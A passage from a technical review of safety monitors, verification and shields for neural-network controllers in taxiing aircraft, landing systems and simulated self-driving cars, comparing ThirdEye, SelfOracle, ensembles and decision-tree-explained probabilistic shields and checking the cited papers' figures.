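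Only VeriX provides a strict guarantee, but its result has the least to do with where the aircraft goes. The other two results bear directly on where it goes but depend on simulated data and fitted models. The three results cannot substitute for one another, because a 95% probability for the aircraft's position, a 95% success rate over many runs and a proof that a twentieth of the pixels suffice describe different things. Averaging them into a single "trust score" would produce a number with no clear meaning.

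### Newer work on taxiing and landing

Researchers have since tried to relate the network's output to the aircraft's behaviour. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* refines an earlier analysis that used TaxiNet's performance on Boeing's images to estimate the probability of error for the whole steering loop. The new analysis separates bright images from dark ones because a pooled error rate can mislead. If the network failed on 1% of bright images and 20% of dark ones, and a tenth of the images were dark, the overall rate would be 2.9%, which overstates the error rate for bright images and understates it for dark ones.

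*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses simulated taxiing to study shields for systems with unreliable perception. Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a set of possible values, whose size is calibrated on sample data so that the set contains the true value with a chosen frequency. The calibration holds only while new data resemble the sample, so this method is also vulnerable to distribution shift.

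Other researchers want to verify the complete loop from camera to steering, which requires a mathematical model of the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model that generates images, and compares the position estimates a network derives from them with those it derives from held-out real images. The paper checks image quality on taxiing but runs its verification procedure only on emergency braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open. A proof of this kind would apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that the generated images matched those from its camera.

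*SAFE-TAXI* (2025) reports physical trials in which four small Night Vapor aircraft taxied under a framework that combines runtime assurance with conflict resolution between vehicles. Unlike the single-aircraft simulations, the trials involved real motion and several aircraft at once. They do not show how the camera networks described above would perform on a full-size runway.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the work on both explanation and monitoring. It studies a network that locates four runway corners in an image, which other software uses to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position out by hundreds of metres. An earlier system, described in *Predictive Uncertainty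 for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), checked whether the predicted points were geometrically consistent with one another. Valentin and colleagues instead examine what the network computes before it predicts those points.

The researchers broke the network's internal signals down into 512 recurring patterns. Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. They classed patterns that appeared at similar rates in all four sources as content, and patterns concentrated in some of them as style. The content patterns they displayed responded to features such as runway edges and threshold markings. Content patterns received about 82% of the weight in the network's final step.

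That percentage is an explanation score, and it does not always reflect important differences in accuracy. In the same paper, a second network, trained from scratch, scored 80%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the first network's score. But its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first, a difference that matters by the two-pixel yardstick.

The patterns were more useful as inputs to a monitor. Valentin and colleagues fitted a formula that starts from distrust and adds a positive amount for each relevant pattern present in the image:

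trust = σ(*b* + Σ βⱼ*a*ⱼ), with *b* ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

Here *a*ⱼ is 1 if pattern *j* is present and 0 if it is absent, and σ converts the sum into a probability. If too few of the expected patterns appear, the system should discard the network's answer. In one setting the formula needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those were content. Given one image with the runway in view and one without its corners, the formula ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. An engineer can also look up which patterns were missing, whereas some alarms report only that an image is unusual.

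However, the task was easy because the negative examples were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, which no network could have located. The test does not cover runways that are visible but half hidden by haze or snow, which a landing aircraft is more likely to encounter. Valentin and colleagues point out a similar weakness in the division into content and style. If all four image sources show clear skies, a pattern that depends on clear skies will count as content. They tested the monitor on stored images, with no aircraft responding to its output.

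## Heatmaps as failure warnings in self-driving cars

An attribution heatmap shows a person which parts of an image influenced a network's decision. In a moving car, nobody can inspect ten heatmaps a second and judge whether each one looks normal. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead feeds the heatmaps to a runtime monitor of the same name, which reduces them to a number and raises an alarm when the number is unusually high.

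The AI controller in their experiments is DAVE-2, a neural network from Nvidia that converts a camera image into a steering angle of up to 25 degrees left or right. It learned by imitating recordings of human driving. In normal conditions, the bright areas of its heatmaps lay along the edges of the lane. In one heatmap from a few seconds before the car left the road, much of the brightness had moved to the background. Stocco and colleagues reasoned that software could learn what normal heatmaps look like and react to anything else. Such software would need no examples of failures, which are too varied to collect in advance.

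### From a heatmap to an alarm

ThirdEye first computes a heatmap for each camera frame with a method called SmoothGrad. Each pixel's value is the amount by which the steering angle would change if that pixel changed slightly. With *f*(*x*) for the steering angle that the network computes from image *x*, the heatmap is

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

These derivatives can change sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad therefore makes 20 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their heatmaps.

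The next step reduces the heatmap to one number. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- *Average:* the mean brightness of all the pixels.
- *Change:* the mean change in brightness since the previous frame, on the theory that an unsure network's heatmap keeps changing.
- *Reconstruction error:* the difference between the heatmap and a copy rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here to just two numbers) and then tries to restore it. This one trained only on heatmaps from normal driving, so it should restore unfamiliar ones badly.

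Each number discards most of the information in the heatmap. Suppose a four-pixel heatmap has values 8, 0, 0 and 0 in one frame and 0, 0, 0 and 8 in the next. All the brightness has moved, perhaps from the lane to a tree, but the average is 2 both times. Stocco and colleagues' printed formula for the change score adds signed differences, here −8 and +8, which gives 0. They also report that all their scores are positive, so the software presumably drops the signs. The change score is 4 if it drops them for each pixel before averaging, but still 0 if it drops them afterwards, in which case the monitor doesn't detect the movement.

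Stocco and colleagues expect the brightness in a heatmap to be more scattered and less intense before a failure. That would lower the average, but the alarm goes off when the average is high. The alarm still warned of most failures in their tests, so the average may work for a different reason from the one they propose.

To set the threshold, they split normal, sunny driving into short windows and keep the highest score in each. (They also tried the mean score, which worked much less well.) They fit a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve suited to positive quantities, to these scores and place the threshold γ so that

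Pr(window's score > γ, in normal driving) = 0.05

On the road, the system warns the driver or the driving software whenever a window's score exceeds γ. The designer chooses the 5% tolerance for false alarms, and the actual rate will match it only if the curve fits well and later driving resembles the sunny laps.

### Tests against a monitor that sees only the camera images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) had already introduced SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images themselves and raises an alarm when an image looks unlike those from normal driving. SelfOracle can detect a snowstorm, but it cannot directly detect that the driving network is badly trained, because it never examines the network.

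The comparison used the Udacity driving simulator, with the car at a constant 30 mph. It covered 21 laps in extreme conditions (darkness, rain, snow, fog and combinations of them) and 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow of varying intensity. Another 20 laps were in sunny weather with faulty driving networks. A tool had made these networks faulty by introducing the kinds of errors developers make, such as wrong labels in the training data. The car left the track 349 times in all, and the faulty networks caused about two-thirds of these failures.

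Stocco and colleagues checked for an alarm in one-second windows placed one, two and three seconds before each failure. At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 m in three seconds. If it brakes at 5 m/s², like the cart in the first section, it stops in 18 m, so it could avoid the failure if it responded promptly. With one second's warning, it would have only 13 m and would still leave the road at about 15 mph.

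Recall is the share of failures that a monitor warns of, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Averaged over the three kinds of lap and the three warning times, ThirdEye's change score had a recall of 99% and a precision of 44%, while SelfOracle had a recall of 86% and a precision of 31%. For warnings three seconds ahead, recall was 98% for ThirdEye and 75% for SelfOracle. The gap in recall was largest for faulty networks, where ThirdEye reached 100% and SelfOracle 74%. In one such case, the car went straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's rose above its threshold only once the car was off the road and the view had become unfamiliar.

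To combine precision *P* and recall *R*, Stocco and colleagues use a score that gives recall much more weight, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm:

*F*₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

The paper reports an average *F*₃ of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, but the second figure looks too low. In extreme conditions, it lists SelfOracle's precision as 23%, its recall as 87% and its *F*₃ as 33%, but that precision and recall give an *F*₃ of 68%. Averaging over separate laps could explain a gap of this size only if precision varied enormously between them, and ThirdEye's figures for the same laps show no such gap. Using 68% instead of 33% would raise SelfOracle's overall average to about 69%. ThirdEye would still be ahead, but by about 23% instead of the reported 49%.

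*F*₃ can also be high for a monitor that raises too many alarms. If 30% of the windows in a test preceded a failure, an alarm that was always on would have 30% precision, 100% recall and an *F*₃ of 81%. ThirdEye's change score had the same precision and recall in extreme conditions. Its alarm was not necessarily always on, because far fewer than 30% of the windows may have preceded a failure, but *F*₃ alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

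The 5% false-alarm rate in this comparison is the target used to set the threshold, not a measured rate. The original SelfOracle experiments show that the real rate can exceed the target in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor is most needed. For DAVE-2, with the same 5% target, Stocco and Calzana measured false alarms in 4.2% of windows in familiar conditions. When the weather changed, the monitor gave warning in 149 of the 196 windows that preceded a failure, but it also raised false alarms in 304 of the other 2,274 windows, or 13.4%.

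### Asking several networks instead

Comparing several predictions for the same image measures a network's uncertainty more directly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares two methods that do this, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with ThirdEye and SelfOracle. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times, switching off a random selection of its units on each run.

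In both versions, the uncertainty score is the spread of the predicted steering angles. If five networks compute angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees for one image, the standard deviation is about 0.6 degrees. If they compute −10, −2, 5, 12 and 20 degrees for another, it is about 10.5 degrees. The mean is 5 degrees in both cases, so the car would steer the same way, but only the second image should raise an alarm.

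Grewal and colleagues used the same simulator, the same DAVE-2 design and the same three kinds of lap, with 265 failures. They varied the strictness of the threshold and report each method at its best setting. These are their averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | *F*₃, all laps | *F*₃, extreme conditions | *F*₃, milder weather | *F*₃, faulty networks |
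|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 78% | 94% | 90% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 90% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 92% | 76% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 66% | 47% | 84% |

ThirdEye now performs worse than SelfOracle overall, although it still does much better on faulty networks. One reason for the reversal is that Grewal and colleagues matched each window to the actual frame rate, which they say changed the results for both older tools. The earlier window was always 15 frames, which covered different lengths of time because the computers recorded the laps at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues also ran SelfOracle with a stricter threshold than before. Because the ranking flipped after these adjustments, it is weak evidence of how either tool would perform on a real road.

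The ensemble's lead is large enough to be harder to doubt, but its figures are also optimistic, because the best threshold for each method is known only after seeing the failures. A carmaker would have to choose one beforehand. In extreme conditions, the ensemble of five networks had a precision of 42%, so more than half of its alarms were false, although Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". Reaching 100% precision in those conditions took 50 networks, and Grewal and colleagues doubt that such a large ensemble is practical in a car.

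### Two objections to heatmap scores

Grewal and colleagues' first objection is that heatmap scores are only a proxy for a network's uncertainty. A heatmap measures how sensitive the steering angle is to each pixel, which can be low even when the angle is wrong. For example, a network could be so badly broken that it steers straight ahead whatever the camera shows. No pixel affects its output, so its heatmap is blank in every frame. The average and the change are both zero, so neither score raises an alarm when the car leaves the road at the first bend. Only the reconstruction error might detect the failure, because a blank heatmap differs from the normal ones. The proxy is even weaker if the heatmap doesn't reflect what the network computes, and tests have shown that this can happen with some heatmap methods.

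Disagreement within an ensemble is also a proxy, since networks with the same training data can share a blind spot and agree on the wrong steering angle. Grewal and colleagues also had to train new networks for their ensembles, which they tested on existing recordings. On the laps with faulty networks, the ensemble's disagreement therefore appears to reflect how unsure its own healthy members were about the scenes that the faulty network had driven into. This evidently works as a warning, but it does not measure the faulty network's uncertainty.

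Their second objection is that heatmaps take too long to compute while driving. On an ordinary processor, the ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle 12.8. Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye to be 105 times slower than the ensembles. Even if they meant the ensemble of five, ThirdEye would take about 260 milliseconds per image. That is fewer than four heatmaps a second, while the simulator produces at least ten frames a second. At 30 mph, the car covers 3.5 m during each computation. A graphics processor or a less thorough version of SmoothGrad would help, but the methods would have to be timed again, because a faster processor would also speed up the ensemble.

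The closest thing to a reply came before the criticism, in 2022, when Stocco and colleagues argued that uncertainty-based methods generally needed too much computation for real-time use and required developers to modify or retrain the driving network. Later measurements undercut the first claim, but the second is partly right. Monte Carlo dropout involved adding layers to the network, and an ensemble requires training extra members, although the original network can stay unchanged. ThirdEye needs neither added layers nor extra driving networks. Stocco and Tonella co-wrote both papers, so the 2024 study in effect revises their own earlier view.

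ThirdEye's remaining advantage is that it examines the network that drives the car, which probably explains its good results on faulty networks. The ensemble looks like the better alarm for a team with the resources to train five networks, but all of the evidence comes from one simulator and one small steering network.

### From warning the car to testing it

Heatmaps may be more useful before a car reaches the road, when a slow computation only delays a test. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, use them to design difficult simulated roads. A series of control points defines the centre of each road. XMutant computes a heatmap for the driving network, picks a control point in a part of the scene that strongly influences the steering, and moves it. It repeats this until the car leaves the road or time runs out. For driving assistance, it found up to 27% more failures than DeepJanus,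 which changes roads at random, and was up to twice as fast. An uninformative heatmap wastes a simulation in XMutant, whereas in ThirdEye it could lead to a missed failure or an unnecessary stop.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that uses positions, speeds and rates of turn, rather than heatmaps or camera images, to forecast where the car could be next. Foresee looks for vehicles or pedestrians that cross or nearly cross the car's path, then replays the riskiest few moments with small changes, such as a faster vehicle in place of a slow one. In the CARLA simulator, it found 38% more failures than a version of the search that used SelfOracle.

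A forecast of the distance between two vehicles has an obvious connection to a collision, unlike the brightness of a heatmap. But Foresee is a testing tool that gets every road user's exact position from the simulator. A monitor on a real car would have to estimate those positions from sensor data.

Surveys suggest that monitors based on explanations are still a small part of the field. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) sort monitors by whether they check a network's inputs, internal signals or outputs. Two of the 16 methods they tabulate use attributions or similar maps, and both combine them with other signals. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Input checks can miss subtle problems, internal checks often need a lot of computing power, and output checks are less reliable when a network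 is confidently wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the patchy coverage partly to separate research communities studying different aspects of the problem. It proposes a common framework and tests it on vision-based landing.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 1 window in 1,000 precedes a failure. The monitor catches 90% of these windows and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In a million windows:

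- 1,000 precede a failure, and the monitor catches 900 of them.
- 999,000 do not, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 49,950 of them.
- The total is 50,850 alarms, of which 900, or about 1.8%, are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of windows that precede a failure, *R* the recall and *q* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Raising recall to 99% would increase the precision in this example only from 1.8% to 1.9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

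The published precision figures are much higher because failures were common in the tests. In SelfOracle's trials in unfamiliar conditions, about 8% of the windows preceded a failure, which is why a third of its alarms for DAVE-2 were correct. If only 1 window in 1,000 preceded a failure, and SelfOracle had the same recall and the 4.2% false-alarm rate from familiar conditions, its precision would also be about 1.8%.

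False alarms matter more if the car brakes to a halt at every alarm. If each window lasts one second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, or about 180 an hour. Some would come in clusters, for example during a stretch of heavy shadow, so there would be fewer separate stops, but the car would still be useless as transport and dangerous to anyone following closely. Stocco and Calzana describe false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous, which is reasonable for a warning light but much less so for an emergency stop. A driver who could switch the monitor off would soon do so, as the test pilot predicted for the F-16.

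The example also favors the monitor by assuming a high failure rate. One window in 1,000 means a failure about every 17 minutes, which is too often for a car on public roads. If the car failed once in 1,000 hours and the monitor performed as before, about 1 alarm in 200,000 would be correct.

Other researchers set requirements that discourage needless intervention. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) holds that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and notes that false alarms reduce availability. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution and asks for a corrected controller that interferes as little as possible.

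A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. When Stocco and Calzana lowered SelfOracle's target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, false alarms in familiar conditions dropped from 4.2% to 0.3% of windows. If 1 window in 1,000 preceded a failure, its precision would rise to about 15%. But its recall for DAVE-2 fell from 76% to 55%, so it would miss nearly half of the failures.

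Adding a second, independent check could reduce false responses if the car responded only when both alarms went off. If the second check also caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms 5% of the time, about 24% of the car's responses would be justified, and it would still catch 81% of failures. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both depend on the same camera in the rain.

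The car could also respond more mildly. An alarm with a precision of 1.8% still means that a failure is about 18 times as likely as usual. By the same reasoning as for the taxiing aircraft, responding is worthwhile if a missed failure is more than about 55 times as harmful as a needless response. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds could well meet that condition, whereas an emergency stop in traffic might not. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) treats the reaction as a design question separate from detection. The ThirdEye experiments address only detection, and Stocco and colleagues leave the car's response to future work.

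## A shield explained by decision trees

The alarms in the previous section look for signs that a network is about to fail. A shield instead checks each action the network proposes against a model of the environment, and blocks the action if its risk is too high. Like the Simplex architecture, a shield needs no knowledge of the network's internals. But it is usually a lookup table that lists the allowed actions for every state, and a table with 200,000 rows does little to explain why a car won't change lanes.

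In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) convert the table into small decision trees. The trees show why the shield blocks an action, but not why the network proposed it. Because the method explains only the shield, it can leave the neural network and its performance unchanged.

### Four kinds of state

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything else that affects them, such as the car's speed. The designer also supplies a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, for example that the car never hits another vehicle.

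The risk of a state over the next *h* steps is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there:

risk(*s*, *h*) = minimum over all policies of Pr(violation within *h* steps, starting from *s*)

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(*s*, *a*, *h*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × risk(*s*′, *h* − 1), summed over all *s*′

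An action's risk therefore assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. For example, a car can brake, with a risk of 2%, or keep its speed. If it keeps its speed, it has a 90% chance of reaching dry road, where the remaining risk is 2%, and a 10% chance of reaching ice, where the remaining risk is 50%. The risk of keeping its speed is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

The designer then sets a threshold ε, and Rieder and colleagues sort the states into four categories:

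- *Safe:* every action has a risk of at most ε.
- *Critical:* some actions have a risk of at most ε and others exceed it.
- *Dangerous:* every action exceeds ε, but no violation has happened yet.
- *Unsafe:* the system has already violated the property.

The shield allows every action with a risk of at most ε and blocks the rest. In a dangerous state, every action exceeds this limit, so the shield allows only the action with the lowest risk. A designer could instead choose a fixed fallback, such as braking or landing. In an unsafe state, the shield allows no action.

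The categories depend on the threshold as well as the road. With ε at 5%, the car above is in a critical state and may only brake. The same state counts as safe at 10% and dangerous at 1%. "Safe" has its everyday meaning only when ε is zero and the number of steps is unlimited. The safe and critical states together then form a safety envelope, because some sequence of allowed actions from each of them avoids a violation forever, at least in the model.

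Shields of this kind go back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which describes placing a shield either before the learning agent, to remove unsafe actions from its options, or after the agent, to replace unsafe choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the probabilistic version that Rieder and colleagues build on.

### An object four metres ahead

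Rieder and colleagues illustrate their explanations with an agent at position 3 and an object at position 7. The shield blocks the agent from keeping its speed, and a human operator asks why. The answer has three levels.

The Level 1 tree assigns a risk category to every state in the model. Here it classifies the state as critical because the distance to the object is between 3 and 10 m.

The Level 2 tree covers only the states that fall in a single leaf of the Level 1 tree, and gives the allowed actions. At less than 5 m, the agent may only brake. At a greater distance, it may also keep its speed.

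Level 3 is an execution tree, which traces what could happen after one blocked action in one state. If the agent keeps its speed, it moves to position 5. From there, the distance reaches zero within two more steps even if the agent brakes.

These figures fit an agent that moves 2 m per step and needs two steps and 2 m to stop. If it brakes immediately, it stops at position 5, 2 m short of the object. If it waits one step, it stops at position 7, where the object is. From 5 m away, it could wait one step and still stop 1 m short, which would explain the 5 m in the Level 2 tree.

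The example also shows why the number of steps the shield looks ahead matters. The collision happens on the third step, so a shield that looked only two steps ahead would find no risk in keeping the speed and would allow it. At the next check, the agent would be 2 m from the object, too close to stop. Rieder and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps in their experiments, which avoids this problem.

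When actions have random outcomes, the execution tree has branches. The software assumes that the agent takes the blocked action and then always takes the safest one. It lists the most probable routes to a violation until their combined probability passes ε, and merges routes that begin the same way. In one frozen-lake test, the tree for a blocked move north shows routes with a total probability of 8%, just over the threshold of 7.5%. The search stops once it passes the threshold, so 8% is only a lower bound on the risk. The tree would look much the same for a move that was almost certain to end in a hole, so an operator who needs to know the difference should also see the risk itself, which the software has already calculated.

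### How small the trees are

The frozen lake is a standard test environment, a square grid with holes in the ice. An agent must reach a goal without falling in, and 5% of its moves slip in another direction. Rieder and colleagues generated ten random lakes at each of ten sizes, from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells. On a laptop, computing the shield took 0.15 seconds for the smallest lakes and 15.4 seconds for the largest, while computing a tree took about two seconds at every size. When holes made up about 4% of the cells, the trees stayed small even for very large lakes. At 20% they grew, because separating critical from dangerous cells takes more questions when several holes are close together.

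In the highway tests, a car has to stay at least 20 m from other vehicles. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft steers in steps of 5° and has to stay near the centreline, with a heading error below 20°. On slippery ground, one turn in ten changes the heading by 10° instead of 5°. The threshold is zero in all of these tests. Tree sizes below are numbers of nodes, which include both the questions and the leaves:

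| Scenario | Size of the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, normal ground | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
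| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Some details are uncertain. For the largest highway scenario, the Level 1 tree has just under 70 nodes and the Level 2 trees average 36, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the aircraft's limit as 0.8 m from the centreline, but the appendix gives 80 decimetres (8 m). The larger figure is more plausible because the Level 1 tree tests whether the aircraft is within 40 decimetres (4 m) of the limit.

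Rieder and colleagues write in their abstract that the trees are "several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield". In the table, this is true of the largest scenario, where the Level 1 tree is about 4,000 times smaller. In the others, it is about 30 to 500 times smaller. Much of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. A single ordinary tree shrinks the largest shield from 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and splitting the tree into levels reduces this to about 100 for any one question. Splitting gives no further reduction in the fixed-speed scenarios.

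With two lanes and variable speed, the Level 2 trees average 33 nodes, but one has 81 and the others are small. The Level 1 tree has nine nodes, so it has five leaves. If at least one leaf is safe and one is unsafe, at most three are critical. There must also be at least three, because one Level 2 tree has 81 nodes and the average is only 33. The whole hierarchy then has about 9 + 3 × 33 = 108 nodes, compared with 113 for the single tree. An operator with one question has less to read, but an engineer checking the entire shield has almost as much to read as before.

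The highway shields took 0.1 to 50 seconds to compute, and the Level 1 trees took 1.3 to 17.4 seconds. Level 2 trees, which the method builds while the system is running, averaged up to 3.6 seconds in the largest scenario. A car at 25 m/s covers 90 m in that time, so the explanation would arrive too late to help with the manoeuvre it describes, though it could still be useful afterwards. Engineers could also compute the Level 2 trees in advance, since each critical or dangerous leaf of the Level 1 tree needs only one.

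### What the shield guarantees

The trees describe the shield and have no effect on what it blocks, so any guarantee comes from the shield and its underlying model. A threshold of zero guarantees that, in the model, the system never violates the safety property, whatever the network proposes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a shield also never interferes with an agent that is already safe.

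In the largest highway scenario, the car crashed a small number of times while training with the shield, even though the threshold was zero. The shield's guarantee applies only within the model, and Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in that model. They had already added the car's previous action to the state, because the simulator uses it to calculate the next speed, but some error remained. An accurate model of real traffic would be far harder to build than one of a simulator, whose behaviour is fixed by a program.

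The taxiing shield also takes the aircraft's heading and offset as known. If a camera network supplied them, an error in its estimates could make the shield look up the wrong state and allow an action that it should block. (Rieder and colleagues couldn't train an agent for taxiing because the simulator's code is not public, so their results there cover only the shields and trees.)

When the threshold is above zero, the guarantee is weaker even if the model is perfect, because the shield limits the risk of each action but the risk accumulates over many actions. Suppose an agent on the frozen lake makes ten moves, each with a 5% chance of falling in, and could retreat to safety after any of them. Every move passes the 7.5% threshold, but the probability of falling in at some point is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

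Heck and colleagues measured this effect with a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest alternative. Rieder and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead, but both shields check one action at a time. In a power-management task with a 1% limit on total risk, the shielded agent had a 47.9% probability of reaching a bad state, the same as without a shield.

They also prove that no shield can solve the problem completely. For example, a coin toss might send an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, where the total risk must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal door only in the first room is within the limit, but one that would choose it in both rooms is certain to die. When an agent chooses the fatal door in the first room, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the choice, it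 may interfere with an acceptable agent. If it blocks the fatal door in neither room, it lets the other agent die. Heck and colleagues therefore give the agent less freedom. Their new shields keep the total risk within the limit and become more permissive as they collect data about the agent's choices. Most of these shields need a record of the agent's earlier actions.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also limit the total risk, by giving the agent a budget. If the budget is 7.5% and the agent makes a move with a 5% chance of a violation, the remaining budget *y* has to satisfy

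0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × *y* ≤ 0.075

so *y* is at most about 2.6%, and the shield blocks a second move with a 5% risk.

Their main concern is that engineers rarely know the probabilities in the model. If a robot slips 5 times in 100 moves, the best estimate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. A shield built on the single estimate can therefore allow too much risk, and this happened in their experiments. Their own shield uses a set of possible probabilities and takes the worst case at every step. The limit on total risk holds if the set contains the true values, which it does with a chosen level of confidence. More data makes the set smaller and the shield less restrictive. But the data must come from the environment where the robot will work, so a model built from summer driving offers no such assurance on ice.

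### What tree size measures

Tree size is unrelated to these problems. Suppose the agent in the example above needed 3 m to stop instead of 2 m because the floor was wet, which the model leaves out. It would then have to start braking at any distance below 6 m, but the tree built from the wrong model has a threshold of 5 m. Both trees have the same shape and number of nodes, and each describes its shield exactly, but an agent using the wrong tree can hit the object.

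Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size. Fidelity is less of an issue here than for a surrogate of a neural network, because they train the Level 1 tree until every leaf contains states of only one category, so it reproduces the risk categories perfectly. This is possible because the model has a finite number of states and the software already has the correct category for each.

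The minimum size of an exact tree depends on which questions are allowed at its nodes. Besides simple comparisons such as "is the speed above 25?", designers can supply custom questions. For the lake, they supplied one about the distance to the nearest hole. For the highway, one question compares the distance ahead with the distance the car needs to slow to the speed of the vehicle in front. This question counts as a single node, but a reader has to know the braking formula to understand it. Rieder and colleagues report that another custom question would shrink the largest highway tree drastically, but that writing it requires detailed domain knowledge. In the extreme case, a designer could supply the question "is this state critical?" and get a tiny tree that explained nothing. Node counts are therefore comparable only between trees that use the same set of questions.

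Rieder and colleagues did not test the trees on people and list a user study as future work. This gap is common in the field. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes researchers for claiming, without human experiments, that decision-tree policies are easier to interpret. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) says that substitutes for user studies are popular because user studies take a lot of time and need a variety of participants. It proposes measuring a policy's run time and memory use. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts leaves but acknowledges that only controlled user studies can show whether pruning a tree helps people.

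Existing user studies mostly test whether people can follow a tree. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a questionnaire in which 15 people worked out what a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network would each do to balance a pole on a cart. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and had to infer the tree's action. The researchers recorded their accuracy, their response times and how much they trusted the tree. In both tasks, the correct answer is whatever the tree outputs, so someone could get a perfect score even if the tree chose bad actions. An engineer reviewing a shield has to notice when the output is wrong, which is harder.

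### Whether a reader would notice a mistake

The taxiing trees suggest that readers could notice some mistakes. The Level 1 tree checks whether the heading error is above 12° on normal ground, or above 7° on slippery ground. Because the heading changes in steps of 5°, these thresholds pick out errors of at least 15° and at least 10°, respectively. At those errors, one more turn in the wrong direction can reach the 20° limit, since a turn can add 10° on slippery ground. An engineer can work this out in a minute and confirm that the model treats slipping as intended. If both trees had used 12°, the engineer would have good reason to suspect an error, which would be very hard to spot in a table with 1,107 entries.

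Readers are less likely to notice a danger that the model leaves out, because the trees show only what the model contains. The third level makes this worse because it exists only for actions that the shield blocks. It can help an operator see that the shield is too cautious, for instance if the tree shows a collision that could never happen. But the highway crashes must have followed from actions that the shield allowed, which have no execution trees. Rieder and colleagues report the crashes from the training runs, but don't say that the trees gave any hint of them. A simple improvement would be to also produce execution trees for a sample of allowed actions, especially those near the boundary, and compare them with what happens in the simulator.

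Readable trees also help only if somebody reads them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a grid-world simulator. The model is human-readable, but the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This is reasonable for a simulator whose rules the software can copy. A physical machine has no such rules to copy, so someone who knows the machine would need to check the model.

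### Trees that replace the network

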